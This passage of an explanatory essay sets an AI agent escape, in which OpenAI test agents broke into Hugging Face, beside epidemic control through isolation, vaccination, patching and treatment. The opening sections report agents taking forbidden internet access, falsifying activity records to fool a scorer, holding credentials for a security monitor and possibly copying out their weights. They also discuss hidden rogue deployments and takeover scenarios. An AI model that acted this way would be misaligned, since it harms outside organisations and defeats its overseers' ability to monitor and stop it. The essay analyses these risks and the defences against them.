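The incident was a breakout, but it is less clear than it should be whether it was also a weight escape. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data, but does not say in its technical report or summary whether any weights left its computers. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the question. Their investigation ended with the events of 13 July and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, when a theft of weights would have been most plausible.

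Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence is consistent with agents having copied out their own weights or set up lasting hidden deployments inside OpenAI. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. This is a weak reason, since a stored copy that nobody is running has no visible consequences.

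File size is slightly better evidence. Among the files OpenAI's agents took, the largest whose size the company gives was 731 megabytes. A 500-gigabyte model would be nearly 700 times as large, so moving it out would take longer and leave more traces in network records. But OpenAI hasn't published the internal model's size or a search of those records. It decided to lock down the weights, but a careful company would do that whether or not a copy had got out. Nothing in the table above would have stopped a copy that did get out.

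### A delay in diagnosis

The formula that Fraser and colleagues used for isolation also helps to explain what went wrong here. In a breakout, shutdown brings ε, the effectiveness of isolation, close to 1, so nearly all the remaining harm is done before the alarm. At Hugging Face, all of the harm was done before the alarm, because the intrusion ended six days before OpenAI's alarm. A faster shutdown would have made no difference to Hugging Face unless someone had also started it sooner.

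The shutdown came on 19 July, 54 days after the agents' first forbidden internet access on 26 May. That was a long delay by the standards of public health. The response to the 2004 SARS escape in Beijing began in about half the time, even though SARS spreads more slowly. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Reviewing the logs daily would be quick for a health department, but that entire spread could have happened between one review and the next.

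However, OpenAI's agents had visible symptoms in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so this was not presymptomatic spread. Staff saw the symptoms each time but misjudged them, as the doctors in Beijing had. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day it used "should" instead of "could".

This kind of delay is easier to shorten than an incubation period. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. It used them on much of its internal coding work and on many training runs, but had not switched them on for these tests. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's existing monitoring was inadequate because it never alerted the researchers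 running the test.

Spread would be truly presymptomatic only if the agents showed no signs that monitors could detect. The agents in July falsified parts of their own activity records, but they did so to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

### The 30-minute rule

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, can use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers any use with tools. The monitors check for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within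 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If both targets are met, agents have about an hour between the monitor's first sign of trouble and the pause. The 19 July alert, which came at 12:03, gives a rough test of the second half hour, from alert to pause. The agents were reading stored secrets by 14:43, and a pause at 12:33 would have prevented that.

The rule would have been harder to apply on 27 June. That alert was genuine, and the responders correctly traced it to a test but did not think it mattered. Under the new rule, a genuine alert leads to a pause even if staff are not convinced of the danger. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a scan of an internal network during a hacking test might well have received a lower rating. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can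 approve restarting it. Restart approval matters because the tests that led to the attack had restarted only a day or two after the clean-up.

Several of the measures would take people out of the process. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, and a system that ends a test if the staff on call do not answer. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. An automatic system will sometimes stop legitimate work because of a false alarm, which does little harm in a research test but more when an agent is halfway through a customer's job.

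OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. But during its investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch the behaviour seen in this incident, so success at detecting it is not strong evidence that they would detect the next one. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because confirming OpenAI's report was outside their remit. The agents had regained internet access more than three days before the breach, so an alarm one day before it could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but still have come two days after the escape began.

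OpenAI also reports that its models attack outside infrastructure far less often when they run with the instructions and software it gives to customers, more than a hundred times less often in some experiments. Developers will still keep testing models with safeguards removed, because they need to know what a model can do without them. Those tests need the strongest sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI now prohibits any direct or indirect internet connection in high-risk tests and puts two independent layers of network controls around them.

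### Agents nobody knows are running

All of these procedures assume that the developer knows about the run it needs to stop. In July, OpenAI knew about the run because it had launched the ExploitGym agents itself and had a record of the test, although it did not know what the agents were doing. In a rogue deployment, agents use processor time that does not appear in any record, so halting every approved run would not stop them.

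METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how likely this was before the incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' chains of thought, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them withstand serious efforts to find and remove them.

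Some of the evidence came from human testers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where he was told to imagine that he was an evil version of its model Claude and to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

METR acknowledged that any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and that each could have private details removed. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships. These concessions make the report more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

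The reassuring half of the conclusion was also likely to become outdated quickly, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". Four months after the assessment ended, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and held credentials for its security monitor. Agents would need this kind of access to hide and defend a rogue deployment, but there is no public evidence that these agents used it for that.

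In an essay after the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents would start by taking over the AI company itself. They would first establish a hidden deployment, then weaken the systems meant to find it, and draw in each new and more capable model as the company develops it. She expected leading agents to be capable of establishing a hidden deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

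The replies, several of which Platformer collected, differed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared much of her concern and worried that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that no company has a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the incident had happened to it. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* was calmer. It attributed the incident to a failure of safeguards in a research set-up with limited protections, and said there was no sign that agents were about to take over everything. Moody objects to the word "rogue" as a humanising label that obscures the real issues.

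Engadget's explanation of the July attack fits the facts, since OpenAI had left its monitors off and had let a compromised test continue. But it does not address Cotra's argument about what more capable agents could do if they tried to hide from people. The 50 per cent figure is an impression that no observation could confirm or refute. Her six-month forecast is more useful because evaluators can test it if they get enough access.

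METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. No second edition had appeared by early December, but METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's own August risk report. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive private data. This review covered the automation of AI research. A company that hands more of its work to agents has more unsupervised activity in which a rogue deployment could hide. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible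 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

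## Vaccinating people and patching computers

Responders have to find a patient before they can isolate them, or an AI agent before they can stop it. Vaccines and patches work without that knowledge because they protect possible hosts. A vaccine prepares a person's immune system for a pathogen it has not yet encountered. A patch removes a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to get in. Both work best before the invader arrives and do little for a host that is already infected.

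### How many people need to be immune

A vaccination campaign does not have to reach everyone. Suppose a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random. Each case would otherwise have infected R0 people, but a share p of those infections now fail, so

R = R0(1 − p)

and R falls below 1 when

p > 1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 3, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. When more than this share of people are immune, an unvaccinated person can still catch the disease from a traveller, but the outbreak dies out. The threshold is higher for more contagious diseases. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives 80 per cent for an R0 of 5 and 95 per cent for an R0 of 20.

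These figures are for people who are immune, and some vaccinated people are not immune. If a vaccine prevents a share E of infections, the share of people to vaccinate is (1 − 1/R0)/E. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* uses this correction. At an R0 of 3, a vaccine with 95 per cent efficacy has to reach 70 per cent of people, and one with 80 per cent efficacy has to reach 83 per cent. At 60 per cent efficacy the required share is 111 per cent, so the vaccine alone could not stop the outbreak even if everybody took it. Efficacy here means protection against catching the disease and passing it on, because a vaccine that only keeps people out of hospital saves lives but does not lower R.

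The bacteriologists Topley and Wilson demonstrated indirect protection in mice in 1923. *Global control of COVID-19* reports that 96.7 per cent of the mice died in cages where none were vaccinated, and about 33 per cent died in cages where all were. In cages where a third were vaccinated, 56.7 per cent died. If vaccination had protected only the mice that received it, about 76 per cent would have died in those cages.

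The formula's threshold is too low when unvaccinated people live close together, because the disease can spread among them even if the country as a whole exceeds it. Canada's long chain of measles infections ran mostly through communities where few people were vaccinated. But vaccination rarely has to stop an outbreak alone. In the earlier example where half of transmission came before symptoms, isolation cut R from 3 to 1.65, so only 39 per cent of people would then need to be immune (1 − 1/1.65).

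### Ring vaccination and the end of smallpox

The member states of WHO resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but progress was slow. The original goal was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population, according to *Smallpox Eradication*. With an R0 between 4 and 10, smallpox has a herd immunity threshold between 75 and 90 per cent, so 80 per cent might not have been enough, even if vaccinators had spread the doses evenly.

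In 1967 WHO intensified its smallpox eradication programme and relied increasingly on ring vaccination, vaccinating the people around each known case. The review article *Smallpox* describes how searchers went from village to village looking for people with the rash. At one time 150,000 of them worked in the Indian subcontinent. They isolated each patient at home or nearby, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off. Then they vaccinated everyone the patient had been near since falling ill, the neighbours, and the residents of every village within five kilometres, using hand-drawn maps and house-by-house lists to check that they had missed nobody. They also telephoned or telegraphed the health authorities in the places where the patient had probably caught the disease or had since visited.

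Ring vaccination could protect even people already exposed to smallpox, because the vaccine can still prevent the disease or make it milder if given within about three days. But the method has the same weakness as contact tracing. In *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004) simulated outbreaks from a handful of first cases and found that vaccinating direct contacts can be enough if doctors diagnose cases rapidly. Even then, the size and length of the outbreaks varied widely by chance, and a strategy that eventually succeeded could seem to be failing for a while.

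Isolation therefore deserves some of the credit for ending smallpox, along with the vaccine. Every vaccination ring included isolation, and the English town of Leicester had fought smallpox with prompt notification, isolation and quarantine since 1877 (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, *Etymologia*, 2024). The combination of vaccination and isolation worked quickly once the programme adopted it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

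Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* attributes its eradication largely to biology. The virus infects only humans, so no animal could bring it back, and it does not stay hidden in the body after recovery. Searchers with little training could recognise the rash. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and left a visible reaction on the skin, so anyone could check whether it had worked. The freeze-dried vaccine tolerated heat, and vaccinators could learn in a few minutes to apply it with a two-pronged needle.

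Few other diseases have all of these properties. Influenza lives in birds and pigs, and COVID-19 spreads from people who feel well.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines achieved

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later, on 2 December. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but the virus spread faster. By then it had reached nearly every country and killed about 1.5 million people by official counts.

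The first dose outside a trial followed on 8 December. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, based on official death counts, or 19.8 million, based on excess deaths, which are those above the normal number for the period. The researchers fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. The higher estimate is 63 per cent of the deaths the model predicts without vaccines. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same without vaccines. They would probably have been more careful in a far deadlier year, so the true number of deaths prevented is likely to be lower, though still in the millions.

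Direct protection of vaccinated people accounted for about 79 per cent of the lives saved, and slower spread and less crowded hospitals accounted for the rest. The vaccines were therefore far better at limiting the damage than at ending the epidemic.

One reason was supply. A year after the first dose, Watson and colleagues put full vaccination at about 69 per cent in high-income countries and under 4 per cent in low-income ones. If every country had reached WHO's 40 per cent target, the vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in the poorest countries. The other reason was that protection against infection wore off within months, and new variants reduced it further. At an R0 of 3, vaccinating everybody with a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of infections brings R down to 0.3. If efficacy wanes to 50 per cent, R rises to 1.5 and the disease spreads again, even though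 everybody is vaccinated. Countries that could afford boosters gave them to restore protection.

Some diseases have no effective vaccine. Researchers identified HIV in 1983 and the hepatitis C virus in 1989, but there is still no vaccine against either. The tuberculosis vaccine is more than a century old and protects adults poorly against the form that attacks the lungs. If a new or altered pathogen escaped, researchers would have to start from its genetic sequence, as they did for COVID-19 in 2020, and hope that it was one of the easier pathogens to vaccinate against.

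### WannaCry and the patch nobody installed

Software makers can usually write a patch much faster than drug companies can develop a vaccine, and copying the patch costs almost nothing. The delay is in getting people to install it.

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, and this one locked the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It got in through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a patch in March. The law firm Penningtons called the infection of England's National Health Service (NHS) "entirely avoidable" in *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*.

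The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examined why the health service had not avoided the WannaCry attack. NHS Digital, which ran the service's central computer systems, had sent urgent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch. But it could not force them to install it, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 hospital trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so outdated software was not the main obstacle to patching. A properly configured firewall would also have kept the worm out of unpatched machines.

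The worm locked staff out of their computers in 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not counted as infected but had disruption, for example because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

A check in WannaCry's own code, rather than patching, stopped it that day. Before locking a computer, the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and it went no further if it got an answer. A security researcher found the address in the code and registered it, and by that evening newly infected machines were no longer locking their files. This gave staff time to work through the weekend and prevent a second wave on Monday. The defenders were lucky that the worm's makers had included a check that an outsider could trigger, and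 they could not count on that happening again. Anyone who removed the check would have had a working worm that only patches and firewalls could stop.

### Conficker and the infections that stayed

Conficker, an earlier Windows worm, appeared in 2008 and infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Microsoft had already released a patch when the worm appeared. Security researchers took control of the web addresses from which infected machines fetched instructions, a technique called sinkholing, and the attackers eventually abandoned the worm.

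Six years later nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to compare how quickly countries had cleaned up. Several governments had set up national centres to help people disinfect their computers, but these had made no visible difference. Infected machines were disappearing even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm that no one controlled was not worth contacting customers about, but the study found that some of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking details. The security firm Trend Micro still counted over 2.5 million Conficker infections during 2017.

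The patch could not have ended the Conficker outbreak even if everyone had installed it, because it closed only one of the routes the worm used. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm* warned of others, including USB drives and shared folders. The worm also guessed passwords such as "1111" and "admin". Nearly four years after the patch came out, Dark Reading reported Microsoft's finding that only 8 per cent of infected systems had been missing the patch.

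The vaccination formula helps explain why worms last so long, since an infected computer stays infected until someone cleans or discards it. If each infected machine infects one more every day and stays online for 100 days, R0 is 100 and the owners of 99 per cent of machines would have to install the patch to end the outbreak. If they cleaned infected machines within two days, R0 would be 2 and half would be enough. Patching is much more likely to end an outbreak when people also remove infections quickly, as the smallpox teams did with guards and ring vaccination.

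### An invader that looks for the next flaw

WannaCry and Conficker could use only the methods their makers had given them. An AI agent that can find flaws by itself may respond to a patch by looking for another way in. A vaccine, by contrast, usually prepares the immune system to recognise several features of a pathogen, which can get around the vaccine only through chance mutations.

One patch may achieve little against an attacker who knows many flaws. Suppose an attacker knows ten, and each is present on a different random 5 per cent of computers. About 40 per cent of computers have at least one of them. If every owner installs a patch for one of the ten, that share falls only to 37 per cent. Patching works well against such an attacker only if defenders find and fix flaws faster than the attacker finds new ones. Patches also can't block ways in that don't depend on software flaws, such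 as the exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

Patches can also help attackers directly. An attacker can compare a program before and after an update, see what the maker changed, and use that to break into machines that have not yet been updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Anthropic's models do this. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws. The first took 31 minutes, and each cost less than $2,000. Human experts would have needed weeks. Microsoft had rated attacks on 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely.

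Attackers sometimes don't need to wait for a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public fix, when he had told them only roughly what it concerned. Publishing a vaccine carries no comparable risk, because a virus cannot use the published information.

### Finding flaws and fixing them in 2026

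AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws found. The standard public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each one a number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November 2026, against 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only at flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, thought that easier discovery had almost certainly caused some of the increase but might not be the only cause.

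Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 629, or about one in eight. After WannaCry, the most useful figure would be how many users have installed those patches, but the dashboard does not include it.

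VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. The ledger and the dashboard's headline figures evidently count fixes differently, but even the higher figure leaves a large backlog, partly because people have to check the models' findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still pending.

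Installing fixes in a hurry creates its own problems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In one week of November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all had outages, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking things. A hospital that delays a patch to test it may therefore have good reason.

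Delay in patching is becoming more dangerous because different people's models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as one reason why, starting in January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. Anthropic expects models to help write the fixes, and it allows more time for systems that cannot be updated quickly, such as critical infrastructure.

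Defenders have the same AI models as attackers and so far seem to have gained more from them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was for now helping research more than attacks. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

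Only a small share of flaws are exploited, but the number rises with the total. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4 per cent or so, which means that twice as many flaws would lead to about 1,400 exploited ones this year instead of 700. The share also reflects the behaviour of human criminals, who have little reason to try a new flaw while old ones still work. An AI agent that had run out of old flaws might try new ones more often.

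A more promising use of AI may be to remove whole groups of flaws before anyone finds them. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude search 25 open-source programs for ways to reduce their attack surface, the parts an outsider can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works". If a maintainer removes an unused feature, its undiscovered flaws go with it, however good attackers are at finding them, though users still have to install the new version.

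### What patching can do after an AI escape

After a weight escape, a copy of the model needs somewhere to run. Patching reduces the number of computers it could take over, and this is easier than protecting every computer in the world. Most of the machines that WannaCry infected, for example, could not run a large model at a useful speed. The important computers are servers with data-centre processors, which have far fewer owners, many with professional security staff. Responders could start with those servers and with the networks around any known copy, much as the smallpox teams started with the neighbours of infected people. They would still have to clean any machines that the copy had already entered.

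In a breakout, patches can keep the model's agents out of other people's systems while the developer works out what to shut down, but they cannot take away the model's hardware.

No amount of patching affects a copy that runs on computers it has not broken into. Suppose each copy sets up h new ones on hijacked machines and w on machines that someone has rented out or supplied willingly. If patches protect a share p of the machines it could otherwise hijack, then

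R = h(1 − p) + w

With made-up values of 1.8 for h and 1.2 for w, R starts at 3, and perfect patching only lowers it to 1.2. The real w could be large. An escaped model with money and a plausible account might look like any other customer to a company that rents out processors, and the company's software would be working as intended. A model might not need to pay at all. People who downloaded LLaMA after the 2023 leak voluntarily ran it on their own machines.

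## Treatment, natural burnout and whether an AI escape ends by itself

Treatment helps the hosts that a pathogen or an AI system has already reached, while quarantine, shutdown, vaccines and patches keep it from reaching new ones. A good treatment makes each case less deadly and sometimes less infectious, but few treatments lower R enough to end an epidemic. An epidemic that nobody stops may still burn out because it runs short of people to infect.

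### What treatment changes

In severe COVID-19, the patient's own immune response probably causes much of the lung damage. The steroid dexamethasone dampens that response and does not attack the virus. Early in the pandemic, many guidelines advised against steroids, while China recommended them for severe cases. RECOVERY, a British trial, tested dexamethasone in hospitals across the National Health Service and recruited its patients in less than three months in the spring of 2020.

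Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that the trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, at 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to usual care alone. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, which matters less when the outcome is death than when it is how people feel. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the dexamethasone group and 25.7 per cent of the usual-care group had died. The dexamethasone patients happened to be about a year older on average, and after an adjustment for age the drug had cut the death rate by 17 per cent. The benefit depended on how ill patients were when they entered the trial:

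| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 34 on oxygen. Among patients who needed neither, more died with the drug than without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the drug clearly did not help them.

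The PALM trial tested drugs that attack the Ebola virus in patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019), from NIH, the US medical research agency that helped run the trial, reports that four treatment centres enrolled 681 people between November 2018 and August 2019. Each patient received one of four drugs at random, along with fluids and other supportive care. Three of the drugs consisted of antibodies, proteins that bind to the virus, and one of these three, ZMapp, served as the comparison.

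Half of the ZMapp patients died within 28 days, against 35 per cent of those who received the antibody mAb114. The antibody mixture REGN-EB3 was added to the trial later, and 34 per cent of the patients who received it died, against 51 per cent of those given ZMapp over the same period. The antiviral drug remdesivir did no better than ZMapp. An independent board found the results clear enough to recommend halting the trial early. PALM had no group that received standard care alone, but *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease* compared PALM's results indirectly with those of other trials and concluded that mAb114 and REGN-EB3 were also better than standard care alone.

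Even the best Ebola drugs worked poorly in patients who already had a lot of virus in their blood. Among patients who received either of the two better antibody treatments, about 10 per cent of those with little virus died, compared with 64 to 70 per cent of those with a lot. Across all four drugs, 19 per cent of patients who arrived within a day of their first symptoms died, compared with 47 per cent of those who arrived after more than five days. The comparison by arrival time was not randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap.

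Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute involved, said of the trial that "effective treatments alone will not end this outbreak". A treatment lowers R only if it makes patients less infectious and they receive it while they could still infect others. In the epidemic model in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, the terms for hospital and intensive care drop out of the equation for the total number of infections, so better care changes how many people die but not how many are infected.

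The influenza drug baloxavir reduces transmission. In *Efficacy of Baloxavir Treatment*, Monto, Kuhlbusch and colleagues (2025) gave 1,457 influenza patients in 15 countries either one dose of the drug or a placebo within two days of their first symptoms, then tested the people living with them. By the fifth day, 13.4 per cent of contacts in the placebo group had caught the virus, compared with 9.5 per cent in the baloxavir group, a relative reduction of 29 per cent. The reduction in infections that caused symptoms was similar but could have been due to chance. Roche, which sells the drug, paid for the trial and helped to design it.

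If that 29 per cent reduction applied to all transmission, baloxavir would bring an R of 1.4 down to 0.99, just enough to end an outbreak. But every infected person would have to take it within two days of falling ill, and people who never feel ill would not know to take it.

### Treating the victims of an AI escape

After an AI system has damaged an organisation's computers, the staff can wipe them, reinstall the software and restore the data from backups. Like dexamethasone, this helps the victim without affecting the attacker. It also depends on the backups the organisation made beforehand. The organisation loses whatever it recorded since its last clean backup, and restoring a backup made after the break-in may also restore the intruder's programs. An intruder with administrator access may be able to delete any backups on the same network.

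Wiping a machine that was running a copy of the model removes the copy as well as repairing the damage. The sooner owners do this, the less time each copy has to set up others, so early wiping lowers R, as an antiviral drug does when patients take it early. But the machine can be hijacked again the next day if the owner doesn't fix the weakness that let the copy in.

The developer may want to treat the model by retraining it to stop the behaviour that led to the escape. This makes sense after a breakout, because the developer has stopped the old agents and will probably want to run the model again. After a weight escape, retraining protects nobody from the copies already outside, because they keep the old weights. It would be like breeding a milder strain of a virus in the laboratory after the dangerous strain has escaped.

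### How an epidemic burns out

At the start of a new epidemic, almost everyone a patient meets can catch the disease. As people recover and become immune, fewer of those meetings cause infections and R falls. It drops below 1 when the immune share of the population passes the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. The epidemic continues past that point because many people are still infectious, and they go on infecting others while their number declines.

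Epidemiologists call the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end of the epidemic its final size, z. In the simplest model,

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The share of people who catch the disease equals one minus the share who are never exposed. Each infected person exposes R0 others on average, so if a share z of the population becomes infected, the average person is exposed R0 × z times. When exposures fall on people at random, the chance of having none is exp(−R0 z).

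Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. For an R0 of 2, a first guess of 50 per cent gives 63, then 72, then 76, and the answer settles at about 80 per cent. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive the final size along with a formula for the largest share of people infected at any one time. Together they give the following figures for an epidemic that nobody tries to slow:

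| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected by the end | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 30% |

At an R0 of 3, more than a quarter of the population catches the disease after the epidemic has passed the herd immunity threshold. At the peak, three people in ten are infected at once, and no hospital system could cope if even a small share of them needed a bed.

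Real epidemics differ from these figures because the model assumes that people mix at random, never change their behaviour and stay immune after recovery. In practice, people avoid each other when their neighbours start dying, and governments close schools. This lowers R, but if most people have not yet had the disease, the epidemic can grow again once life returns to normal. People also vary in how many others they meet. Those with the most contacts tend to catch the disease early, and their immunity then blocks more transmission than an average person's would. Modellers have repeatedly found that fewer people are infected in total as a result.

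Some outbreaks end by chance long before immunity matters. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, compare a disease that most patients pass on to a similar number of people with one that a few patients spread to many and most spread to nobody. At an R0 of 3, a single case of the first disease fails to start an epidemic about 6 per cent of the time. For the second, with the degree of unevenness they chose, the figure works out at about 76 per cent.

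Ebola spreads in this uneven way. *Beyond R0* compares the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa with the 1918 influenza. The two diseases had a similar R0, between 1 and 2, but Ebola infected only about a thousandth as many people, partly because it spread unevenly and partly because health care and public health measures were better.

### Burnout in Manaus

The Brazilian city of Manaus, with more than two million people, had a nearly unmitigated COVID-19 epidemic. It confirmed its first case in March 2020, and by early May deaths were four and a half times the normal number. Cases then fell and stayed low for months, even though the city relaxed its restrictions.

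Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, used antibodies in donated blood to estimate that 76 per cent of people had caught the virus by October, with a wide range of 67 to 98 per cent. The formula predicts 89 to 94 per cent for an R0 of 2.5 to 3. Antibodies had faded so fast that only about a quarter of October's donors still tested positive. The rest of the estimate comes from a model of the fading, which they asked readers to treat with caution.

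Immunity probably did not end the first wave by itself. R had fallen below 1 by late April, when at most 46 per cent of people had caught the virus, which is below the herd immunity threshold of 60 to 67 per cent. Buss and colleagues think that restrictions and more careful behaviour combined with growing immunity to end the wave.

The lull lasted until December. A new variant, P.1, had appeared in the city around mid-November, and its share of sequenced samples rose from zero to 87 per cent in about seven weeks. *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil* (Faria, Mellan and colleagues, 2021) estimates that P.1 was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as the earlier virus and evaded 21 to 46 per cent of the immunity from earlier infections. Fading immunity alone was unlikely to explain the second wave.

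In a rough calculation, if 76 per cent of people are immune and R0 is 3, R is 0.72 and the disease dies out. If the variant is twice as transmissible and evades around a third of that immunity, about half the population can catch it and R is close to 3 again. Between 2 November and 9 January, 3,144 people in Manaus died of severe respiratory infections, nearly as many as in the whole epidemic up to October.

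### When burnout gives way to endemic disease

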